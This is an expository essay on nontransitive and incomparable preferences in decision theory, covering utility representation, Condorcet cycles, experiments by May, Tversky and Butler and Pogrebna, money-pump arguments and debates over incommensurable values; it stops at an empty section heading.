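# Nontransitive and incomparable preferences: Fishburn's measurable utility, Moulin's choice axioms, and learning from comparisons

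## What do transitivity and completeness require, and what do they buy?

Decision theory studies how preferences and beliefs should guide choice. It describes a person's preferences with a preference relation, which records whether the person prefers one option to the other in each pair. The standard theory assumes that this relation is transitive and complete. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. If both assumptions hold and there are finitely many options, each option can be given a number, called its utility, so that preferred options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number. The best choice is then an option with the highest utility. Much of economics relies on utilities, as do most methods for training computer systems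 on human comparisons.

People have long disputed both assumptions. In *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, the American decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1991) reviewed about forty years of argument over transitivity alone. Many economists and decision theorists insisted that transitivity was essential to rational choice and attributed apparent violations to faulty experiments or careless choices. Others thought that a careful person might really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, as this one does, is called a cycle.

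### Preference, indifference and incomparability

Suppose a renter compares two flats on the same corridor that are alike except that one costs 50 dollars a month less. She strictly prefers the cheaper one. If the rents were equal, she would be indifferent, meaning that she would consider the flats equally good and any discount on one would make her prefer it. She then compares the cheaper flat, which is small and next to her office, with a house that has a garden and is an hour away by train. After thinking it over, she cannot say that either is better. But she doesn't consider them equally good, because ten dollars off the rent of one would not make her prefer it, so the flat and the house are incomparable for her.

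All of these cases come out of a single relation, "at least as good as":

- She strictly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A.
- She is indifferent when each is at least as good as the other.
- A and B are incomparable when neither is at least as good as the other.

*Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1968), a survey of the field, allows for the same cases. In later work on cycles, however, Fishburn adopted another convention, which starts from strict preference and treats a person as indifferent between two options whenever they strictly prefer neither. Under that convention the renter is "indifferent" between the flat and the house by definition, so ties and incomparable pairs are recorded the same way.

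Completeness requires that every pair be comparable. How demanding this is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, since the renter must sign one lease or the other. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may not have formed a judgement about every pair. The entry's example is whether anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, require only that any gaps in a rational person's preferences can be filled without violating transitivity.

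Transitivity comes in several strengths, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out. From strongest to weakest:

- **Full transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This constrains indifference as well as strict preference.
- **Transitivity of strict preference only.** Someone can prefer A to B while being indifferent between B and C and between A and C. Full transitivity fails here, because two indifferences in a row ought to make A and B equally good. No chain of strict preferences has gone wrong, however.
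- **Acyclicity.** No chain of strict preferences returns to its start. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, still passes.

If a person's strict preferences are acyclic, any finite set of options contains at least one to which she prefers no other. She can find it by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to one she strictly prefers. Without cycles she never returns to an earlier option, so she eventually runs out of moves. But acyclicity is not enough to guarantee that scores for the options can fully represent her preferences.

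### One number per option

She needs the full strength of both assumptions for that. A utility function u assigns each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A is at least as good as B. On a finite set, such a function exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive.

To construct the numbers, let u(A) be the number of options, including A, that A is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If she strictly prefers A to B, then A's count also includes A itself, which B's count does not, so u(A) > u(B). By completeness, if A is *not* at least as good as B, she strictly prefers B, so u(B) > u(A). The numbers therefore rank every pair of options as she does.

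A cycle makes any such assignment impossible. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

An incomparable pair can't be represented by numbers either, but for a different reason. For any two real numbers, either they are equal or one is larger. Equal numbers for the flat and the house would mean a tie, which she denies, and unequal numbers would mean a preference she doesn't have.

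A relation that is transitive but incomplete causes less damage than a cycle, because it can still have what Fishburn's survey describes as a one-way utility: if she prefers A to B then u(A) > u(B), and if she is indifferent then u(A) = u(B), but her preferences cannot be inferred from the numbers. Take the flat, the same flat at a higher rent, and the house, and suppose the house is incomparable to both. If the flat has utility 2 and the same flat at the higher rent has 1, the house can have 0, 1.5 or 3, and each assignment is consistent with her preferences. An adviser who simply maximises utility will send her to the house if it has 3 and to the flat otherwise, though nothing in her preferences supports the difference. With a cycle, even a one-way utility is impossible, because the inequalities required by her strict preferences contradict each other.

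The restriction to finite sets matters too. In Fishburn's example, a person compares pairs of real numbers by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. This relation is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function. A utility function would have to give each value of the first number its own interval of the number line, to fit all the second numbers. The first number has uncountably many values, but the line has room for only countably many separate intervals. Larger sets therefore need a further technical condition.

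These numbers give only the order of the options, not the distances between them, so any other numbers in the same order do equally well. Averaging them is therefore meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory compares an even chance of two options with utilities 2 and 4 to an even chance of two others with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if we relabel the top option 10 instead of 5, the order of the four options stays the same, and the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3.

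### Lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Meaningful distances between utilities require a richer set of options, such as one that includes lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for example a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between this lottery and Bangkok for certain. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. The zero point and the unit are conventions, as with temperature, but the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is always three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff.

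The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when this method of measurement works. Their theorem needs four axioms about preferences between lotteries, given here in the form Fishburn's survey uses:

1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity**, in its full form.
3. **Continuity.** If a person prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some other mixture of P and R is worse than Q.
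4. **Independence.** If a person prefers P to Q, then for any third lottery R and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, they prefer "P with probability p, otherwise R" to "Q with probability p, otherwise R".

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

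The basic idea of the proof is to repeat the holiday measurement for every outcome. We fix a best and a worst outcome, and for each outcome x we find the probability u(x) at which the person is indifferent between x and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Independence lets us replace every prize in a lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The lottery then reduces to one gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. Between two such gambles, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

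A handful of numbers now determines a person's preferences between infinitely many lotteries, including ones the person has never considered. Fishburn works through an example that Daniel Bernoulli wrote about in 1738. A merchant makes 10,000 dollars if a ship arrives and loses 50,000 if it sinks, which has a probability of one in ten. With insurance, the merchant would make 6,000 or lose 24,000. The expected profit is 4,000 without insurance and 3,000 with it. But if the uninsured gain and loss have utilities of 2 and −20, and the insured gain and loss have utilities of 1 and −6, then expected utility is −0.2 without insurance and 0.3 with it, so buying the policy is the better choice.

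Each axiom has its critics. The measurement relies on completeness more than it may seem to, because it assumes that the traveller becomes indifferent at some probability. She might prefer the Cardiff lottery when the chance of Cardiff is above 0.9, prefer Bangkok when it is below 0.5, and have no view in between. Fishburn reports that the game theorist Robert Aumann rejected completeness and worked out a version of expected utility theory without it.

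The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. Many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing otherwise. With u(0) set to 0, and after subtracting the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 either way, the first preference requires 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). The second requires the reverse, so no utility function can satisfy both. People defend this pattern by saying that certainty is worth something and only the first choice offers it, and it isn't obvious that they are being unreasonable.

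Fishburn's theory of cyclic preferences drops transitivity and independence but keeps a form of continuity. The prize citation in *Peter C. Fishburn*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, contrasts von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, which is transitive and linear, with Fishburn's, which is neither. "Linear" means that the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, which independence ensures. Theories of incomparable options drop completeness instead.

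### A consistent membership with a cyclic majority

Whatever one thinks about individuals, groups can produce cycles without any member making a mistake. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the basic example in 1785. Three voters rank three options:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking is complete and transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each majority is two to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives each ranking to a third of a population of any size, which makes every majority two thirds.

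No option here is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other option in pairwise comparison. Fishburn's survey describes how this affects elections that compare two candidates at a time and eliminate the loser. If A meets B first, A survives and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B survives and then loses to A. The candidate who enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the winner. Every voter has a utility function, but no utility function can represent the electorate's majority preferences, because any single score per option must contradict or ignore at least one of the three majorities.

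Fishburn asked whether preferences that form a cycle of this kind can still have a numerical measure. He answered yes in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982), by attaching a number to each pair of lotteries instead of to each lottery. The economist Hervé Moulin asked what one should choose when no option beats all the others. His method, as in *Axioms of Cooperative Decision Making* (Moulin, 1988), is to state principles that a rule for choosing ought to satisfy and find out which of them are compatible.

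Neither Fishburn's theory of cycles nor Moulin's work on tournaments allows for incomparable options. Fishburn did study incomplete preferences in other work listed in his 1968 survey, some of it on expected utility. But his cyclic theory treats every absence of strict preference as indifference, and in a tournament one of any two options always beats the other. To apply their results to the renter's flat and house, one first has to decide how to record her answer of "neither", for instance as a tie, which loses part of what she said.

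## Can a reasonable person's preferences run in a cycle?

A single person can end up with the same cycle as Condorcet's three voters by treating each attribute of the options as a vote. Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, illustrates this with an experiment by Kenneth May, who asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
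|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

A is more intelligent and richer than B, B is more intelligent and better looking than C, and C is better looking and richer than A. A student who picks the partner who is better on more attributes therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Seventeen of the 62 students answered this way, and the other 45 gave transitive answers.

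Random answering would not produce this result. Three comparisons allow eight sets of answers, two of them cyclic, one in each direction. If the students had flipped coins, about eight would have given each cyclic set, but May found 17 who gave one and none who gave the other. Still, each student made each comparison only once, so some of the 17 may have changed their minds between questions. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) concluded from evidence of this kind that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations.

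Counting attributes ignores how far ahead one partner is on each. But May's students had only words like "good looking" and "rich", which rank the partners without showing how far apart they are, so it isn't obvious what the students should have done instead.

### Ignoring small differences

Cycles can also come from a sensible way of handling unreliable information. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the brighter one. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Take three applicants:

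- A scores 120 and has six years of experience.
- B scores 123 and has four years.
- C scores 126 and has two years.

A and B are within three points of each other, as are B and C, so the employer decides by experience and prefers A to B and B to C. But C is six points ahead of A, so the employer prefers C to A.

Tversky thought that people did this outside the laboratory too. A car buyer intends to get the simplest model for $2,089 but agrees to add power steering, because the new price of $2,167 seems only negligibly higher. The buyer adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 for the same reason. After several more additions the price is $2,593, and the buyer realises that the extras are not worth $504 and would rather have the simple car.

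To test the idea, Tversky designed five gambles. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances as sectors of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when two gambles were adjacent in the list and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

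Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, each faced every pair 20 times, mixed in with other gambles. Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, five of them significantly so by Tversky's statistical test. One participant chose each gamble over the one with the next smaller prize between 75% and 85% of the time. If those preferences were transitive, the $5.00 gamble would be the favourite, but the same person chose it over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

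Few participants were willing to defend their cycles. Most told Tversky afterwards that preferences should be transitive and that theirs were. In a second experiment, in which students chose between college applicants, one participant looked at the record and said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After Tversky explained the rule about small differences that had led to the cycle, however, the same participant called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices".

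### Regret and the weight of large differences

A person who ignores nothing can also have cyclic preferences. Fishburn's example has four acts, meaning options whose prize depends on which of four equally likely states turns out to be the true one:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Act 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
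| Act 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Act 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Every act offers the same four prizes with the same chances, so anyone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. But Act 1 pays $1,000 more than Act 2 in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. The same is true of Act 2 against Act 3, Act 3 against Act 4, and Act 4 against Act 1. Fishburn expects some people to prefer the first act in each pair because it pays more in three states out of four, and their preferences then run in a cycle. Other people may have the opposite cycle. They imagine choosing Act 1 and getting $7,000 when Act 2 would have paid $10,000, and they give that regret more weight than the satisfaction of getting $1,000 more in each of the other three states.

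Tversky had a general model that covers all of these cases. To compare A with B, a person first takes the difference d between them on each attribute, measured in subjective value. For Fishburn's acts, the attributes are the four states. The person then converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage with a function φ, which may vary between attributes and satisfies φ(−d) = −φ(d), and prefers A to B if

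φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … + φₙ(dₙ) > 0.

If every φ just multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum equals a score for A minus a score for B. Each option then has a single number and the preferences are transitive. But other functions are possible:

- **Counting attributes.** φ is 1 for any positive difference. Act 1 beats Act 2 by 3 to 1.
- **Ignoring small differences.** φ is zero, or close to it, until the difference reaches a threshold.
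- **Regret.** φ grows faster than the difference. If it is the square, with differences in thousands of dollars, Act 1 has three advantages of 1 and one disadvantage of 9, so Act 2 wins.

Tversky proved that when options vary on three or more attributes and each φ is continuous and increasing, this method is transitive only if every φ is a constant multiple of the difference. So if large differences on any attribute count even slightly more or less than in proportion to their size, some of the possible options form a cycle.

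A defender of transitivity can reply that Fishburn has described the outcomes in too little detail. For someone who feels regret, receiving $7,000 after turning down $10,000 is a worse outcome than receiving $7,000 after turning down $6,000. "Act 1 when the alternative was Act 2" is then a different option from "Act 1 when the alternative was Act 4", and the cycle disappears because no option occurs in two comparisons. However, redescribing options this way would remove any cycle, so if we always allow it, transitivity no longer rules anything out.

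The reply is more convincing when the person has a further goal. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) imagine a competition that rewards whoever picks the portfolio with the higher return. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B yields $3 million for certain. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. The returns are independent.

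A beats B whenever A yields $4 million, which has probability 2/3. B beats C whenever C yields $2 million, which also has probability 2/3. C beats A with probability 5/9, because it always wins when it yields $5 million (1/3) and wins with $2 million when A yields $1 million (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). Someone who wants the reward should therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If she relied on transitivity and chose A over C, she would have a 4/9 chance of winning instead of 5/9. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, concludes from this that obeying transitivity can make a person worse off. The example does show that choosing in a cycle can be the best policy, but her preference for a higher chance of the reward is transitive. She chooses portfolios only as a means to the reward, and those choices form a cycle because each portfolio's chance of winning depends on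 its rival.

### Do the experiments show real cycles?

The claim that Tversky's participants had cyclic preferences depends on treating the majority of a person's choices as their preference. *Transitivity of Preferences*, a 2011 paper by the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives an example of how this can mislead. A student meets his advisor three times a week, and each time he offers her two of three places. She picks the alumni centre over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 of 30. He suspects she is irrational, but she always picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days. Her ranking is transitive on any given day but changes from day to day, so adding up her choices creates a cycle, just as adding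 up the votes of Condorcet's voters does.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether a person's choices could all have come from transitive rankings, given that the ranking may vary from one trial to the next. Write P(AB) for the probability that the person chooses A over B. Some share of the time, the ranking in force has both A above B and B above C. That share must be at least P(AB) + P(BC) − 1, since the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 without overlapping. In all of those rankings A is above C, so

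P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

This condition is called the triangle inequality. The advisor satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another advisor violates it by choosing A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time, which gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce these percentages, even though his majority choices are transitive. With up to five options and no ties, satisfying every inequality of this form is also enough to guarantee that such a mixture exists.

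Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of the inequalities. But 20 choices per pair is a small sample, and only one of the six broke them by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 people, whom they did not select for a tendency to cycle. They used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set of money gambles, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Each person answered all three sets, which gave 54 sets of answers. Only two of these violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person.

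They also objected that participants in these experiments were forced to choose and could not answer that they were indifferent or had no preference. Someone who would have given either answer may instead pick each option about half the time, and small accidental majorities can then form a cycle. A forced choice between incomparable options can thus look like a preference.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that majorities were a poor test but argued that the triangle inequality had a similar flaw. Suppose someone makes all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the reverse cycle. Every round is cyclic, but the overall shares are 0.66 for A over B, 0.66 for B over C and 0.34 for A over C. These satisfy the inequality, because 0.66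 + 0.66 − 0.34 is 0.98, which is below the limit of 1. Detecting the cycles requires looking at each round's three answers together.

Birnbaum also questioned Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical assumption that each answer was an independent draw from the same mixture of rankings. If it were, two rounds close together should be no more alike than two rounds far apart. But for 15 of their 18 participants, nearby rounds were more alike.

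Birnbaum still agreed that there was very little evidence for Tversky's cycles. Most participants in the 2011 experiment seemed to have one transitive ranking and make occasional errors. In an earlier experiment on similar gambles with 327 people, Birnbaum and a colleague had estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences. However, Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's gamble experiment and reported many people who cycled in the predicted way. But they counted cycles by majorities, a measure that the advisor's case gives reason to doubt.

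Butler and Pogrebna got stronger results with different lotteries. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick sets of three lotteries, modelled on the portfolio example. Each student made every pairwise choice twice, with other tasks in between. In the set that produced the most cycles, the tickets were:

- the likely ticket, which pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise
- the sure ticket, which pays £10
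- the long shot, which pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise

About 59% of the answers to this set were cyclic. The average over the ten main sets was 26.5%, against 6% in a control set. Coin flips would give 25%, so the average alone is weak evidence of cyclic preferences. The repeated answers are stronger evidence. On 366 occasions a student gave the same three answers to a set both times, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cycles. With the three tickets above, 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle twice, preferring the likely ticket to the long shot, the long shot to the sure ticket, and the sure ticket to the likely one.

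Butler and Pogrebna also checked whether rankings that vary between trials could explain the results, by asking the students to choose from all three tickets at once. Any ranking that puts the sure ticket first also puts it above the long shot, so students choosing by such rankings should not pick the sure ticket from the three more often than they pick it over the long shot. They picked it from the three 48.5% of the time, but over the long shot only 35.5% of the time. This counts against a mixture of fixed rankings, but it does not establish that the students had stable cyclic preferences, because adding the third ticket may have changed how they saw the other two.

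*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) applies a method that separates preferences from mistakes. The method assumes that each person has fixed preferences and gives the wrong answer to a question with some probability e. A person therefore answers the same question differently on two occasions with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18% of people reverse themselves, e is 0.1. Once the error rates are known, one can estimate how many people really have each pattern of preferences. Birnbaum, the sceptic about Tversky's cycles, found convincing cycles in three of the eleven sets. An estimated 51% of the students had a truly cyclic preference for the three tickets above, and the average over all sets was 18%.

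These cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one that Butler and Pogrebna's portfolio example would suggest. People who go for the more probable winner prefer the likely ticket to the sure one, but most of the students preferred the sure one. Regret predicts the direction they showed, as Butler accepted in reply. Between the two rounds, the students had to rank the three tickets. Afterwards, 33 people who had given this cycle the first time gave some other pattern, while only 13 moved to it. Birnbaum's model does not allow for preferences that change in this way, which complicates the 51% estimate. The model did fit the other two sets well, with estimates of 34% and 38%.

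The evidence so far suggests that stable cycles are rare with Tversky's gambles but common with some lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna designed to produce them. This is enough to show that cyclic preferences exist, but it doesn't settle whether it is reasonable to have them or to act on them.

### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they allow a trader to take a person's money for nothing. Take someone with the Warwick students' cycle, and suppose that each of her three preferences is strong enough for her to pay 50p for the better ticket. She starts with the likely ticket, and a trader makes her three offers:

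| Offer | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | likely ticket and 50p | sure ticket | £0.50 |
| 2 | sure ticket and 50p | long shot | £1.00 |
| 3 | long shot and 50p | likely ticket | £1.50 |

She accepts each trade because she prefers what she receives. At the end she has the ticket she started with and £1.50 less. The trader can then start again. After eight rounds she has spent £12 and still has only the likely ticket, which pays £11 on average.

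This requires that her preferences stay the same as she loses money and that the trader knows what they are. Tversky, who presented the argument, did not think it proved that his participants were irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice. Someone who uses this shortcut is in effect assuming that nobody has arranged the options to exploit it, as Tversky had in his experiment. But some of the harm doesn't depend on a trader. If an employer with cyclic preferences compares applicants two at a time and eliminates one each time, the order of the comparisons decides who gets the job, as it decided the winner with Condorcet's three voters.

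### Can foresight stop the pump?

A common reply is that the victim of the money pump must be very short-sighted. If she knows that the three offers are coming and that she would accept them all, then the first offer is a choice between keeping the likely ticket and ending up with the same ticket and £1.50 less, so she refuses it.

She also escapes if she works out more carefully what she would do at each point. Suppose refusing an offer ends the trading. At the third offer she would accept, because she prefers the likely ticket to the long shot. If she accepts the second offer, she will therefore end up with the likely ticket and £1.50 less. She would rather keep the sure ticket, for which she has paid 50p, so she would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between the likely ticket for nothing and the sure ticket for 50p. She accepts it, refuses the second offer, and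 ends up with a ticket she prefers to her original one.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in the book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), sets out versions that work against people with foresight. One of them, applied to the same tickets, goes as follows. She holds the likely ticket, and the trader announces three offers in advance:

1. She can pay 50p to end the trading and keep the likely ticket.
2. If she declines, she can swap it for the long shot at no charge, which ends the trading.
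3. If she declines that too, she can swap it for the sure ticket at no charge, or keep it.

Again she reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take the sure ticket, since she prefers it to the likely one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the long shot and the sure ticket, and she would take the long shot. So the first offer is a choice between the likely ticket minus 50p and the long shot, and she prefers the likely ticket by more than 50p. This time her foresight leads her to pay for a ticket she could have kept for nothing by declining all three offers.

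She could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to decline everything and sticking to it. At the third offer she would then have to keep the likely ticket, even though she prefers the sure one and can have it for free. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he holds that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still ahead. If he is right, cyclic preferences can lead a careful person to pay for something that was free. She can avoid this if it is rational to stick to a plan against a later preference. A person with transitive preferences doesn't face this dilemma in the example, because she finds one of the three tickets at least as good as the others and can get it without paying.

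So the argument tells against the combination of cyclic preferences with always choosing by one's preferences among what is still available. It doesn't show which of the two to give up. (A related argument concerns people who find some options incomparable, and raises different issues.)

### Transitive money and missing mixtures

Fishburn objected to the money pump on more basic grounds. In a 1991 article quoted in Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), he wrote that the argument "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world". Brandl and Brandt take the transitive thinking to be about money. The trader treats a preference for one ticket over another as worth 50p, whatever trades came before, and adds up the payments on a single scale. But someone who rejects a single scale for tickets need not accept one for combinations of tickets and money. She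 might pay 50p for the sure ticket and then refuse the next swap, even though she would have accepted it on its own.

This is a fair objection to the assumption that she will pay at every step, but it is weaker against the conclusion. If she does make all three trades, she has the same ticket as before and £1.50 less. She doesn't need transitive preferences to regard that as worse, only a preference for more money over less when everything else is the same. To avoid the loss in the way Fishburn suggests, she has to be unwilling to pay for at least one of the swaps, and having cyclic preferences doesn't guarantee that.

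Fishburn also argued that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. He thought decision theorists insist on transitivity because it seems obvious, because they want practical affairs to be orderly and because maximising a number is efficient. He saw some merit in these reasons but did not think they made cycles irrational. On this view, a preference is how two options compare for a person. She can report it honestly without promising to trade on it whenever someone asks, and the money pump argument concerns such trading.

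Brandl and Brandt add that the trader never offers a mixture of the options. Suppose that the person's three preferences are equally strong, and that she can choose a lottery with a one-third chance of each ticket. Compared with any single ticket, this lottery gives her one chance in three of something better, one in three of something worse and one in three of the same. On Fishburn's way of measuring preferences, she does not prefer any single ticket to the lottery. Under his theory, some mixture is always at least as good as every alternative, even when the preferences are cyclic. If she could choose that mixture at the start, she would not pay to swap it for any later offer.

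However, this protects her only until someone draws the ticket. She then holds the likely ticket, the sure ticket or the long shot, and the trader can return with an offer that she prefers. She would have to refuse it, which again means sticking to a plan. The reply works better where the mixture is itself the final outcome, as in Brandl and Brandt's example of a national budget that delegates can divide between rival proposals. A divided budget never turns into one of the proposals, so if the best division is available, the pump cannot start later.

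## Can two options be incomparable without being equally good?

The renter who could not rank the flat against the house denied that they were equally good, because ten dollars off the rent of one would not have made her prefer it. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a well-known version to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose that a law firm offers her $90,000 a year and later raises the offer to $91,000. She makes three judgements:

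1. Law at $90,000 is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law at $91,000 is better than law at $90,000.
3. Law at $91,000 is not better than music.

If law at $90,000 and music were equally good, anything better than law at $90,000 would also be better than music. Law at $91,000 would then be better than music, which contradicts her third judgement. So the two careers are not equally good, and she has already denied that either is better.

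The argument relies on full transitivity. Without it, a person can be indifferent between music and each of the law jobs while preferring one law job to the other, which is how Fishburn's convention describes her. But "indifferent" then covers both someone who would change careers for an extra dollar and someone who would not for an extra thousand. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incomplete preferences. They suggest that her judgements are a problem for rational choice, if at all, only when her preferences are assumed to be complete.

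### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Critics of the argument accept that she hesitates, but suggest that one career may be better for her and she doesn't know which, because she has never lived either life. This explanation is plausible if she is unsure how the careers would turn out, but less so if she knows what each would be like and still can't say which she wants more, since there may be no hidden judgement for her to discover.

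The philosopher John Broome attributes the hesitation to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because "bald" has no exact boundary. Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the same way, so it is neither true nor false that law at $90,000 is better than music. Raz thinks it is false that law is better, false that music is better and false that they are equally good.

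Broome argues that vagueness leaves no room for Raz's view. If the firm keeps raising the salary a dollar at a time, law eventually becomes clearly better than music. If the careers start out incomparable, the point at which law becomes better is presumably vague. At some salaries, it is false that music is better but not quite false that law is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that in such a case law *is* better, so there must be an exact dollar at which law becomes better. Hardly anyone believes that, so Broome concludes that the careers were never incomparable in Raz's sense. The principle is controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who have published counterexamples to it.

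Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, agrees with Raz that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Chang also gives the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, yet their work is too different for them to be equally creative. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable",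 and that the same reasoning would prove that a man with no hair isn't bald, since losing a single hair never makes anyone bald.

What she should do depends on which view is right. If she is merely ignorant, she should find out more. If the careers are on a par, she may choose either, and Raz says the same of incommensurable careers. If "better" is vague, it may also be vague which choice is justified. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. On this definition, a person can have complete preferences even if many of her options are on a par, because she may have settled on one of the reasonable rankings. But if she hasn't, assigning each career a single utility implies a comparison she hasn't expressed, whichever explanation is right.

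### A set of utilities instead of one

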